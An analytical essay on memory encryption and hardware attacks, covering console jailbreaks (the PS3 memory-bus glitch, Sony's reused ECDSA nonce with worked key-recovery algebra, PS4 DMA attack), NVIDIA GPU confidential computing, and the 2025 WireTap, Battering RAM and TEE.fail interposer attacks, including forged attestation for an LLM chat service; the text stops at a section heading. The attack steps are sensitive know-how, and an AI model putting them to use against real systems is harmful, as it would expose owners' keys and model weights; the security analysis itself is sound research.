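In December 2010, Bushing, Sven and other members of the hacker group fail0verflow compared the security features of the Xbox, Wii, Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 in *Console Hacking 2010*. They found that only the Xbox 360 encrypted and hashed its memory. Student slides from the University of Arizona list encrypted memory for the PlayStation 3, but fail0verflow had worked on the machine directly, so its findings deserve more weight. The group did not treat graphics memory separately in its comparison.

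Sony let owners install Linux through a feature called OtherOS. A hypervisor blocked Linux from accessing the graphics chip and the hypervisor's own memory. It did this with a page table, a list in DRAM that determines which parts of memory each program can reach. Only the hypervisor could write to this table.

George Hotz, already known for hacking the iPhone, released an attack on this arrangement in January 2010, as Hackaday's *PS3 exploit released* (2010) reported. He connected an FPGA to a single line of the memory bus and programmed it to send a 40-nanosecond pulse when he pressed a button. The security researcher Nate Lawson worked out the details from Hotz's code, in an analysis that PS3 Central's *How The PS3 Hypervisor Was Hacked, Now Fully Explained* (2010) reprinted:

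1. Linux asks the hypervisor for a block of memory and for a large number of page table entries that all point to it.
2. Linux gives the block back. The hypervisor starts erasing the entries one by one, and the owner presses the button. The pulse probably stops at least one of these writes from reaching the memory chip, so an entry survives. The hypervisor now considers the block free, but Linux can still write to it.
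3. Linux asks for new address spaces, each with its own page table, until the hypervisor happens to put one of these tables in the freed block.
4. Linux writes entries into that table which give it access to all of memory, including the hypervisor.

The large number of entries made up for the owner's poor timing, because almost any moment during the erasing would do.

Encryption alone would not have prevented the old entry from surviving, because a lost write has the same effect as a replay. A hash stored in DRAM might also have failed if the pulse suppressed the hash's update too, but a hash stored on the processor chip would have exposed the stale entry. Separate keys for Linux and the hypervisor would have blocked step 4. Lawson suggested a software fix in which the hypervisor would read each entry back after erasing it and halt if it was still there.

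Bushing and colleagues called the attack academic. It was unreliable, it needed awkward hardware, and few people knew what to do with a copy of the hypervisor. Sony still removed OtherOS from existing consoles, but it could not fix the hardware weakness. The PS3 Developer wiki's *Vulnerabilities* credits a hacker with repeating the glitch in 2025 on the last PlayStation 3 model. Another modification, which Time Extension's *History In The Making* (2026) describes as injecting data into memory, uses only a Raspberry Pi Pico, a hobbyist microcontroller board.

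### How the PlayStation 3 fell to pirates

Piracy arrived later in 2010 with PSJailbreak, a USB device that emulated a hub with several devices attached. The console read each device's description twice, first to learn its length and then in full. PSJailbreak gave a normal length the first time and zero the second. This made the kernel write past the end of a buffer and over a pointer, which then led to the attacker's code.

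The Xbox 360's hypervisor would have blocked that code, but Sony's marked any page as executable at the kernel's request. The attackers never took control of the hypervisor or the coprocessor that held Sony's secrets, but a modified kernel was enough to run copied games from the hard drive. The coprocessor would also decrypt Sony's programs for anyone who controlled the kernel, because it did not check where requests came from.

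The flaw in the hard drive's encryption shows why memory encryption must vary by address. Sony encrypted every sector with the same key and the same starting value, and stored no hashes. An owner could copy a film onto the drive, find its sectors, overwrite them with encrypted sectors from anywhere else on the drive, and play the "film" to get the decrypted contents.

Sony's protection against old software versions had a similar gap. The console read its startup programs from flash and ran them, then read them again to check them. Hardware between the flash chip and the processor could supply an old version for the first read and the current one for the second. Huang's proposed Snoop-RAM would have done the same with main memory.

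### One number, used for every signature

The failure of Sony's signing keys was a separate matter. Sony signed its software with ECDSA, a standard method in which a signature consists of two numbers, R and S. The signer computes

S = (e + kR) / m

where e is a hash of the file, k is Sony's private key, and m is a number that the signer must choose at random for each signature. R depends only on m. An outsider with one signature has two unknowns, k and m, and only one usable equation.

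Sony used the same m every time. With two signatures, there are two equations for the same two unknowns, and Bushing and colleagues' slides give the solution:

m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R

Suppose that m is 5, k is 7 and R is 3, and that two files have hashes of 9 and 24. The values of S are then 6 and 9. Anyone who sees the signatures can compute m = (9 − 24) / (6 − 9) = 5, and then k = (5 × 6 − 9) / 3 = 7. Real signatures use huge numbers and divide modulo a large prime, but the algebra is the same.

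To read the signatures, fail0verflow first had to obtain the decrypted startup programs. One of those programs copied a list of banned software into protected memory without checking the list's length, so an oversized list overwrote the program. The group then calculated several of Sony's private keys, but not yet the one for games. Prado writes that Hotz then published a private signing key and that Sony sued him and later settled.

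Sony made this mistake when signing the software, before any of it reached a console, so memory encryption is irrelevant to it. The mistake was also a severe class break, because consoles that trusted the key accepted the hackers' signatures as genuine.

### PlayStation 4: attacking through the companion chip

The PlayStation 4 uses GDDR5 as both main and graphics memory. fail0verflow's talk and slides about its attack on the console do not establish whether Sony encrypted or checked this memory. In *Console Hacking 2016*, marcan (2016) said that writing to it would give an attacker the whole machine, and warned designers, "don't assume we can't own DDR5, because we will." But the group did not try it.

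The group chose the PCI Express link between the main chip and its companion chip, the southbridge. PCI Express is a standard connection that lets devices read and write memory by DMA. The hackers cut the wires, attached the southbridge to a PC, and attached the main chip to an FPGA board that imitated the southbridge. All traffic between the two chips then passed through the hackers' equipment.

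At first they carried the traffic over a serial cable at about 115 kilobits per second, a tiny fraction of the normal speed. The console still worked because PCI Express tolerates long delays. A memory bus is a harder target, even when both run fast, because its chips have to respond within a fixed number of clock ticks.

The main chip had a defence against rogue devices, an IOMMU, which limits the addresses each device can reach, but Sony used it carelessly. To read from flash, the kernel gave the southbridge access to a small buffer, 32 bytes in the example on marcan's slides. But the IOMMU could open memory only in pages of 64 KB, 2,048 times the size of that buffer. The buffer was on the kernel's stack, so the false southbridge could overwrite the return addresses there and take control. The group then copied out the kernel and the browser's code.

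Encrypted DRAM would not have stopped this if the hardware also decrypted data for the southbridge, which had legitimate business in memory.

Sony protected another link on the same board much better. The security processor inside the main chip keeps some data in external storage, which it reaches over a connection that is easy to intercept. According to fail0verflow's *PS4 Aux Hax 2*, the processor encrypts this data with a key that only it can use and authenticates each transfer, so any altered transfer fails. This protection adds little overhead because the amount of data is small.

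Most later attacks needed no soldering. Synacktiv's *This is for the Pwners* describes the usual chain, in which the attacker exploits a bug in the browser, escapes its sandbox, and then exploits the kernel. The PlayStation 4 had no hypervisor, so the kernel had the highest privilege on the main processor. Hackers kept finding new bugs as Sony patched old ones. *PS5/PS4 “Lapse” Kernel exploit released* (2025) reports a flaw that was present up to PlayStation 4 version 12.02, more than eleven years after the console's launch.

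Volodymyr Pikhur's conference abstract, *Mess with the best, die like the rest (mode)*, describes a chain of exploits and hardware attacks that began at the southbridge, ran code in the secure bootloader and extracted private keys. Even so, Prado knows of no widely documented public break of the console's hardware root of trust.

### PlayStation 5: the hypervisor returns

Whether the PlayStation 5 encrypts its DRAM is also undocumented. The console has a feature called execute-only memory, which is easy to confuse with encryption. PS5 Wiki's *eXecute Only Memory (XOM)* explains that a setting in the page tables lets the processor run certain code but stops software from reading it. This setting does not change what a probe on the memory wires would record.

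Hackers released the first public kernel exploit for the PlayStation 5 in October 2022, nearly two years after the console's launch. It used a bug from the PlayStation 4. Andy Nguyen, who found the bug on both consoles, said in Stevivor's *PS5 jailbroken using old PS4 exploit* (2022) that Sony's fix seemed to have disappeared when the company moved to a newer version of FreeBSD, the underlying operating system.

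On the PlayStation 5, a new hypervisor stopped attackers from reading or changing the kernel's code even after they had taken over the kernel. *Byepervisor* (SpecterDev, 2024) reports that the hypervisor largely withstood attacks for years, and discloses two flaws in it. Owners could exploit these flaws only on consoles running system software version 2.50 or earlier.

On 31 December 2025, hackers began discussing a leak of keys from the PS5's boot ROM, according to IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak*. That headline overstates the leak's effect. Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* says that the leak doesn't enable an immediate jailbreak, although Sony can't simply patch existing consoles. A console hacker quoted on Hacker News adds that an attacker would still need secrets from the console's fuses, or a bug in the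 boot ROM.

TechSpot writes that the leaked keys verify the bootloader's signature. If they only did that, the leak would hardly matter, because nobody could sign anything with them. Keys that decrypt the bootloader would be more useful because researchers could read its code and look for bugs, but they still could not replace the bootloader.

Around the same time, the researcher tihmstar presented an attack on AMD's security processor. The abstract, *Opening pAMDora's box and unleashing a thousand paths*, describes using a series of software bugs to reach the highest privilege level on the chip's most secure core. King of Computer Media's *German security researchers have successfully bypassed the PS5’s security mechanisms* (2026) reports custom code running on a retail PlayStation 5, but says some findings do not carry over directly to the console. The article also describes a flaw known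 from the PlayStation 3, in which the chip reads a program once to load it and again to check it.

### Ways in, compared

In the table, a serious break means control of the main processor's most privileged software, or of something that starts before it. The times run from the console's launch to the attack or its publication.

| Console | Memory protection | Years to first serious break | Way in |
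|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | None | 0.3 | Boot process: key read from the link between two chips |
| Xbox 360 | Code encrypted, hypervisor also checked, graphics data in the clear | 1.1 | Software: hypervisor flaw |
| Xbox One | Encrypted; checks not publicly specified | 12.3 | Boot process: voltage glitches |
| Xbox Series X | All traffic encrypted, some regions checked | None published after 6 | – |
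| PlayStation 3 | None, according to fail0verflow | 3.2 | Memory bus: glitch |
| PlayStation 4 | Undocumented | 1 to 3 | Software: kernel error, exploited by DMA from a false companion chip |
| PlayStation 5 | Undocumented | 3.9 | Software: hypervisor flaws |

The PlayStation 4 figure is a range because the group published the attack some time after carrying it out. According to marcan, the work began after a conference in December 2014, and the group explained the attack two years later. PSDevWiki dates the attack to the console's launch, but marcan took part in it. If the definition counted control of any kernel, the PlayStation 5 figure would drop to about two years and the Series X figure to under four.

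Only five of the seven consoles can be used to test whether encryption delays attackers, because we don't know whether the other two encrypted memory. Three of the five did and two did not. If encryption made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 10 chance that the three encrypted consoles lasted longest. In fact, the unencrypted PlayStation 3 outlasted the encrypted Xbox 360, and a result at least this favourable to encryption would occur by chance one time in five.

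The PlayStation 3 may have lasted three years for reasons that had little to do with its security. Michael Steil argued during the fail0verflow talk that people break consoles mainly to run Linux and their own programs, and that the PlayStation 3 survived because it already allowed this through OtherOS. In 2009 Sony launched a slimmer model without that feature. Steil counts 12 months from then until the console was broken, the same as for the Xbox 360. Sony then removed OtherOS from the older machines, which angered the people who were able to break them. Software quality also differed between the consoles. The PlayStation 4 lacked a hypervisor, and a patch was lost on the PlayStation 5.

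The individual attacks are better evidence than the dates. Of the first breaks in the table, only Hotz's went through the memory bus. The console he attacked had unprotected memory, and encryption alone would not have stopped him. That only one first break used the memory bus could mean that encryption drives attackers elsewhere, but it fits equally well with attackers usually finding an easier way in whether or not memory is encrypted. For example, marcan's group passed over the PlayStation 4's memory because the link next to it was easier to attack.

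Sony's handheld PlayStation Vita comes closest to a console with HBM. Lu (2015), in *Hacking the PS Vita*, notes that its DRAM was stacked on top of the processor, where ordinary probes could not reach it. Lu therefore could not take the usual first step of recording memory and instead found a software flaw, which in 2015 was still the only known way to run native code on the device. *Glitching a $20k Piece of History* (2019) describes Lu's later work on glitching the Vita's startup.

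## NVIDIA's two choices: plain HBM, encrypted GDDR7

NVIDIA's main AI accelerators have their HBM in the same package as the processor, and the company relies on this as an obstacle like the one that stopped Lu. When it released confidential computing for its H100 accelerator in 2023, it left data in HBM unencrypted. In 2025, it encrypted the memory traffic of another accelerator, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose memory chips sit on the circuit board.

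Confidential computing runs code in a hardware-isolated environment that can prove its state to a remote user. A typical user rents a GPU from a cloud company and doesn't want that company to read the data or the model.

### A design that began with film copy protection

The H100's protections also come from copy protection. Earlier NVIDIA GPUs kept the decrypted frames of Hollywood films in a protected region of memory. The display circuit could read this region and send the picture to a screen. If any other unit of the chip read from it and then tried to write outside it, the hardware raised a fault. When confidential computing emerged, a few NVIDIA engineers asked whether the same approach could protect computation.

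NVIDIA's engineers first tried confidential computing on the Ampere generation, the H100's predecessor, changing only the firmware. Only a small security processor could copy data out of the protected region, and it encrypted the data first. This kept data confidential, but it did not hide code or protect the integrity of either. Full support needed new hardware. The engineers later wrote that they had requested this hardware late in the H100's development.

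The engineers wrote that on-package HBM "is considered secure against common physical attack tools, such as interposers". They also listed memory bandwidth among the things that confidential mode does not slow down. They did not give lateness as their reason for leaving HBM in plaintext, but the timing may have shaped the design. A firewall only handles traffic from other devices, whereas memory encryption affects every memory access and needs circuits for every memory channel.

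### How a model reaches the H100's memory

The H100 divides its memory into a large protected region and a small unprotected one. One firewall blocks the host machine, connected over PCI Express (PCIe), from accessing the protected region. Another blocks other GPUs, connected over NVIDIA's NVLink.

The GPU works together with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, which encrypts that machine's memory. A model's weights get from there to the GPU as follows:

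1. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on session keys.
2. The GPU produces an attestation report, which contains hashes of its firmware and settings. It signs the report with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip. The virtual machine checks the signature, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked the GPU's certificate, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values. The GPU accepts programs only after these checks.
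3. The virtual machine encrypts the weights with a session key and puts the ciphertext in a "bounce buffer", a stretch of ordinary memory that the GPU can read.
4. A copy engine in the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks its authentication tag, decrypts it and writes the plaintext to the protected region.
5. The GPU's cores read the plaintext weights from HBM at full speed.

The weights therefore cross the PCIe link as ciphertext, but they travel between the GPU and its HBM as plaintext.

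Transfers over PCIe have confidentiality, integrity and freshness. They use AES-GCM, a form of AES that produces an authentication tag and mixes in a 96-bit value that changes with every message. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the receiver uses its own count instead of one sent with the message. If an attacker replays an old message, the count no longer matches and the check fails.

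One counter at each end is enough to ensure freshness here because messages on a channel arrive in order. Memory reads have no such order, so SGX needs a counter for every block.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested the firewall of an H100 from the host's side. They made about 4.2 million four-byte reads to cover the 16 MB window through which a host normally controls the GPU. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations still returned such a value. NVIDIA has not documented what these locations do, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain why they must stay readable.

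They also found that NVIDIA encrypted the contents of the GPU's control messages but left most of the bookkeeping data around them in plaintext. A malicious host could change this data to reorder, repeat or skip commands. Neither finding gave access to the contents of HBM.

The firewall controls who can ask the GPU for data, but it leaves the data in memory unencrypted. The PlayStation 3 also combined access rules with plaintext memory, and Hotz got around the rules by disturbing a single memory wire. NVIDIA's firewall can work only if attackers cannot reach the wires inside the package.

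### Basic and sophisticated attacks

Nertney and Mandakolathur divide possible attacks into two lists. NVIDIA intends its confidential mode to withstand software attacks, cryptographic attacks, attempts to put back old software or data, and "basic" physical attacks. It does not intend the mode to withstand denial of service or "sophisticated" physical attacks. Their example of a basic attack is an interposer on PCIe or DDR memory, the ordinary memory of the main processor. (Protecting DDR is the job of Intel or AMD, and researchers attacked their protection with interposers in 2025.)

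Gu and colleagues specifically exclude from this threat model attacks in which someone opens the package to probe its internal connections or the HBM. They consider such attacks difficult because modern packages have many layers and dense wiring, and an attacker would run a high risk of destroying the chip.

Chen's team at Microsoft trusted only the processor chip, while NVIDIA trusts everything in the package, including separate memory chips. The consoles partly support both positions, since Lu could not get into the Vita's stacked memory, but Xbox 360 owners did drill into the package of the drive controller. Those owners had to cut only one wire, however, whereas an attacker recording HBM traffic must read over a thousand lines while the chip is running.

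Unlike Chen's threshold, NVIDIA's two categories don't include a price, so a customer cannot tell from them how much money an attacker would need. A government might be able to afford a laboratory attack that a data-centre technician could not.

At least one large customer adds its own precautions. In 2026 Apple began to extend Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for a phone, to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company does not rely solely on confidential computing to stop attackers with privileged access. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. The ledger makes it harder to add a tampered machine unnoticed, but it could not by itself reveal that someone had opened one of the listed GPUs.

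### Encryption for memory on the board

NVIDIA sells the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition for both AI and graphics. NVIDIA's *Where AI and Graphics Converge* calls it the first "universal" GPU with confidential computing. The card has 96 GB of GDDR7, the current generation of graphics memory, according to a datasheet from NVIDIA. OpenZeka's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*, a reseller's specification page, gives a memory bandwidth of 1,597 GB per second over 512 data lines. Each line therefore carries

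1,597 × 8 ÷ 512 ≈ 25 gigabits per second

which is nearly twice the rate of the Xbox Series X's memory wires.

In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced support for the card's confidential mode in its release notes. The description of the mode includes the sentence "Transactions between the GPU and external video memory DRAM are encrypted." The notes describe the corresponding modes for two HBM-based products, the H100's Hopper family and the B200, in similar terms but omit that sentence.

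If the cipher is AES, the card has to process about 100 billion blocks per second at full bandwidth, 2.9 times the load on the Series X. About 57 of the pipelined engines that would suit that console could handle this load. NVIDIA may have arranged the work differently, but it would not have needed a new kind of circuit.

### What NVIDIA has not disclosed

The release notes do not specify the cipher, how it varies with the address, or how many keys it uses. They also do not mention an integrity check or replay protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur treat the details of encryption algorithms as outside the scope of their white paper.

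The white paper lists replay as a threat but explains replay protection only for messages that enter or leave the GPU, so the list does not establish that GDDR7 has freshness. The stated goal for interposers on memory is that they "cannot leak data or code", which covers only confidentiality.

The card's memory capacity also makes a full SGX-style check unlikely. Tags and counts as large as SGX's would occupy about 24 of its 96 GB. NVIDIA's notes list dozens of functions that do not work in confidential mode, but no loss of memory on this scale. A smaller check is still possible, since a short tag might fit into space reserved for error correction, and hardware can check selected regions, as the Series X does.

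Deterministic encryption would reveal little about model weights, because they stay the same while the model runs. But a customer's prompts and the model's intermediate results change constantly, so an observer with an interposer might learn something about them from repeated ciphertext. Without an integrity check, the observer could also corrupt the results.

NVIDIA has also not published how much encrypting GDDR7 reduces performance. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* names the RTX PRO 6000 as a GPU with confidential computing, but its measurements come from the HGX B300, a server whose GPUs use HBM. The headline figure is up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations of load and input length that NVIDIA tested reached 98%. Across all 14, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%.

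These losses come from parts of the system other than memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced them on a server with eight B200s. The two work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in low figures, but they compared each workload on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. They found three main costs:

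- The main processor needs 15.7 microseconds to submit a piece of work to the GPU, compared with 3.45 microseconds normally, because the command channel is encrypted. A simulated step of text generation with 181 separate submissions took 2.41 times as long. When the programmers bundled the work into a single submission, the step took only 1.04 times as long.
- Transfers over PCIe reach only about 10 GB per second, because a single core of the main processor does the encryption for each GPU.
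- Encrypted traffic between GPUs slows work that needs a lot of it. Training on eight GPUs ran 10% to 13% slower, whereas a well-configured model answering requests lost 1% to 3%.

The PCIe figure of 10 GB per second comes from encryption software running on one processor core, so it isn't the speed limit of encryption in general. If the circuits in the RTX PRO 6000 keep up with the full memory bandwidth, they encrypt up to 160 times as much data per second.

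Someone with the card could measure fairly directly how much GDDR7 encryption reduces bandwidth by loading a large block of data, having the GPU read it repeatedly within a single submission, and comparing the bandwidth with confidential mode on and off. They would need an ordinary clock or the GPU's global timer, because NVIDIA restricts the usual timing functions in confidential mode to prevent leaks. The comparison would not reveal the effect of encryption if the card encrypts its memory in both modes, and NVIDIA has not said whether it does. Comparing the usable memory in the two modes would also show whether the card sets aside space for tags.

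### Is the B200's HBM encrypted?

The RTX PRO 6000 and the B200 both belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, so the B200 is a closer comparison than the older H100. But published accounts disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding model weights in GPU memory, states that confidential mode on both Hopper and Blackwell controls access to HBM but leaves its contents in plaintext. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100, a close relative of the B200, introduced HBM encryption. It did not test this, because no cloud company yet offered the B100 in confidential mode.

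NVIDIA's own documents fit the first account better. The release notes mention encrypted memory traffic only for the RTX PRO 6000. In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two improvements in Blackwell, encrypted NVLink and a faster way to encrypt PCIe traffic, but not encrypted HBM. They refer in passing to keys that encrypt "GPU memories". But the white paper also covers Hopper, whose HBM NVIDIA's engineers had described as unencrypted, so the phrase is weak evidence that Blackwell encrypts its HBM.

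Asad and Grunseid are inconsistent about whether GPU memory is encrypted. In their introduction, they describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but the encrypted paths they then list are PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink. They did not audit the B200's security. They found that confidential mode barely slows the GPU, but that could be true with or without memory encryption, because an encryption engine that kept up with the memory would not reduce throughput.

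They found that confidential mode reserves only 700 MB of the B200's memory and leaves the usable 183 GB unchanged. An SGX-style integrity check on all the HBM would take up tens of gigabytes, so the B200 almost certainly does not have one.

### Why NVIDIA encrypted one memory and not the other

If the B200's HBM is in plaintext, as seems likely, NVIDIA encrypts the GDDR7 on one GPU but not the HBM on another of the same generation, and supports both in the same release. The most obvious difference between the two is the wiring. An attacker can reach the GDDR7 connections on the board with an interposer, but has to open the package to reach the HBM connections. NVIDIA promises to resist interposers but not attacks that open the package. The choice also matches the reason the engineers gave for the H100.

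The Blackwell pair also makes the H100's late start a less convincing explanation. NVIDIA had another generation to plan for confidential computing before the B200. It added encryption to NVLink but apparently still left HBM unencrypted.

Speed is the main rival explanation for leaving HBM unencrypted, since HBM carries several times as much data per second as the RTX PRO 6000's GDDR7. *CloakLM* argues that encrypting HBM would impose prohibitive overhead on every access. NVIDIA's engineers did not make that argument, and it does not hold for GPU memory in general, because the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its GDDR7. It may or may not hold at the speed of HBM. NVIDIA could also have had both reasons, because a company that considers a package safe has little reason to accept the overhead of encryption inside it.

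However, NVIDIA has not always encrypted exposed wires. In Hopper's eight-GPU confidential mode, NVLink traffic leaves the package and passes through separate switch chips in plaintext. Gu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA presentation that attributes the lack of encryption to performance. NVIDIA encrypted NVLink traffic in the next generation.

The RTX PRO 6000 shows that encrypting external memory at about 1.6 TB per second is feasible, since customers can already buy a product that does it. Exposed wiring is a good explanation for why NVIDIA encrypts the GDDR7 but not the HBM in the Blackwell pair, but this is still an inference.

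NVIDIA and Microsoft also agree on one point. Both encrypted graphics memory on the board instead of relying on its speed to deter probing.

### Rubin, AMD and Google

NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends confidential computing from one server to a whole rack. VentureBeat wrote that the rack "encrypts every bus" across its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink connections between them. If "every bus" includes the lines between each GPU and its HBM, Rubin would be a major change from Hopper.

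NVIDIA's wording does not establish that Rubin encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential AI Solutions* states that the Rubin rack "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", but "protects" need not mean "encrypts", since NVIDIA protected the H100's memory with a firewall and left its contents in plaintext. The same page claims more generally that confidential computing encrypts and protects models in use, but it also makes this claim for Hopper, the H100's architecture. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the encryption more narrowly, as covering data that travels between GPUs and main processors over high-speed interconnects.

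| NVIDIA GPU | Memory | Links between GPUs in confidential mode | GPU memory traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | HBM in the package | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| B200 (Blackwell) | HBM in the package | Encrypted | Probably plaintext |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | GDDR7 on the board | None: one GPU per virtual machine at release | Encrypted |
| Rubin | HBM in the package | Encrypted | Not publicly established |

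NVIDIA's practice is a poor guide to what other companies do. AMD's Instinct accelerators and Google's TPUs also use HBM. AMD, like NVIDIA, sells chips to other companies that operate them, but Google runs its TPUs in its own data centres, so it may worry more about a thief or a dishonest employee than about the machine's owner. Only a statement about the memory traffic itself, as specific as NVIDIA's about GDDR7, would establish whether either company encrypts HBM. A general promise of confidential computing is not enough, because NVIDIA made that promise for the H100 too, and the H100's HBM is not encrypted.

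## The 2025 attacks on encrypted server memory

The virtual machine that controls an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode relies on the encrypted memory of an Intel or AMD processor. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on such memory: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each used an interposer between a memory module and its socket, and none broke the cipher. The attacker also had to control the server's operating system, but confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from someone with that control.

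The attacks affected Intel's SGX, which protects a single program called an enclave, and Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. DDR5 is the current generation of server memory, and DDR4 is the previous one.

| Attack | Memory | Technologies broken | What the interposer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Recorded ciphertext |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Redirected memory accesses |
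| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Recorded ciphertext |

### Reading secrets from repeated ciphertext

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed both WireTap and TEE.fail. According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap applied to third-generation Xeon server processors, and TEE.fail extended it to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. Intel describes the method as building a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to plaintexts. This works because the encryption is deterministic.

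A secret key has too many possible values for such a dictionary, but a processor often handles a key in small pieces. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on their attack, shows how this makes ECDSA vulnerable, the signature method that Sony misused on the PlayStation 3. For each signature, the processor calculates with a new secret number m, a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it fetches one entry from a short table of precomputed values.

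If m has 256 bits and the processor takes four at a time, the table has only 16 entries. At each step, the observer sees which of 16 known ciphertexts appears and so learns four bits of m. After 64 steps, the observer knows all of m and can calculate the private key with the formula that broke Sony's signatures. This attack needs only one signature, whereas Sony's attackers needed two because they had to calculate m first.

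The researchers used this method to extract a Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel server with all current security updates. Each server has its own such key, which certifies the keys used to sign its attestation reports. With the stolen key, they could sign a report stating that any software was running under SGX or TDX, even if it was running on an unprotected computer.

Researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature to these processors that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor. Bad Update used software to watch ciphertext on the Xbox 360, and AMD's feature blocks that method, but it can't block a probe on the memory wires.

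Chuang and colleagues intercepted memory traffic for under $1,000 using second-hand equipment. They say earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one version of the setup fits in a 17-inch briefcase and that the attacker doesn't need to reconnect it after the attack.

The damage from a stolen key depends on how many machines share it. Intel can revoke one server's key once it learns of the theft. But all the validating computers on the blockchain platform Secret Network shared one master key, and the researchers obtained it by attacking a single enclave, a class break like that of the first Xbox.

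### Why server memory lost its freshness check

Early SGX resisted this kind of attack with its write counts and tree of counters, but it protected only a small region of memory. Chuang and colleagues give a limit of 512 MB, compared with 1 TB for the server version.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains why Intel stopped using the tree. To cover more memory, Intel could either store more counters on the processor or add levels to the tree. The first option requires on-chip storage to grow in proportion to the protected memory. Each extra level covers eight times as much memory but adds another fetch when the processor checks a block.

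Gueron's figures for the original design show what this would mean for 1 TB of data:

- Tags and counts would take up about 274 GB.
- With the original number of levels, the top level would need 32 MB on the processor instead of less than 4 KB.
- To keep the top level under 4 KB, Intel would need five more levels. A fully checked read would then fetch up to 11 blocks from DRAM instead of six.

Caching the counts would avoid many of these fetches but would not recover the lost memory. Intel therefore removed the tree and switched to AES-XTS, which varies the encryption by address but not by write. According to Johnson and colleagues, the remaining slowdown is a small delay on each memory access. The Xbox 360's ciphertext could repeat because its changing whitening value had only 1,024 possibilities. The server designs have no such value, so their ciphertext repeats whenever the same data is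 written to the same address again.

Intel's engineers disclosed these consequences in the paper, which they first published in March 2021, more than four years before WireTap. In a comparison, they state that server SGX provides neither integrity nor replay protection against hardware attacks. They add in a footnote that the encryption protects confidentiality only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. WireTap and TEE.fail both observed ciphertext repeatedly while the data was changing, a case the footnote excludes from that protection.

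Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that even the old SGX sent addresses over the bus unencrypted, and that an observer could learn secrets from the pattern of accesses.

Restoring freshness at this scale is still a research problem. *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) proposes letting the processor use data before the check on it is finished, and replacing the tree of counters with a "forest" of authentication tags. It reports that this design is 10% faster than its nearest competitor, but neither Intel nor AMD has announced a server processor that uses it.

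### Battering RAM: misbehaving after the check

Without the tree, Intel needed another defence against aliasing, in which two addresses refer to the same memory location. Server SGX encrypts all enclaves with the same key and separates them by controlling which addresses each may use. If aliasing makes one of an attacker's enclave's addresses refer to another enclave's data, the processor decrypts that data for the attacker.

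Johnson and colleagues describe two replacements for the lost protection. A spare bit in the server's error-correcting memory marks data that belongs to SGX, so that ordinary software cannot read or alter it through an alias. They knew of no hardware they could add to detect aliases between two enclaves while the server was running, so trusted firmware checks for these once, at startup.

Battering RAM evades that check with an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts and then redirects addresses, much as Huang's proposed Snoop-RAM would have waited until the first Xbox finished its check.

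Researchers at KU Leuven built the interposer for the Battering RAM attack for less than 50 euros and used it to extract sensitive data from protected servers. The year before, the same team had published BadRAM, an attack that used equipment costing $10, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded by adding checks at startup, but Battering RAM bypassed them on both SGX and SEV-SNP. It worked only on DDR4, because DDR5 sends commands to the memory in a different format.

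### A forged processor with a borrowed GPU

TEE.fail matters for AI accelerators even though it doesn't attack their memory. A remote user first checks the processor's attestation report, which identifies the software in the virtual machine. That software then checks the GPU and reports the result. If the processor's report is false, the user can't trust the software's result for the GPU either.

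NVIDIA's attestation requires a report signed by a real GPU, but Goodin explains that the report is not tied to a particular virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues could therefore present a report from a GPU in another computer as their own. They demonstrated this on two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

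Encrypted HBM would not have prevented this, because the user's data never has to reach the GPU that signed the report. A company that releases the key to its model weights after a successful attestation could lose the weights in the same way. The attack does not expose data that users have already sent to uncompromised machines, because the attacker has to get users to connect to a fake one.

Tying the GPU's report to one virtual machine would stop attackers from borrowing it. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could still attach a genuine GPU to a fake virtual machine and read the weights there before they were encrypted for the GPU.

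### Whether physical attacks should be out of scope

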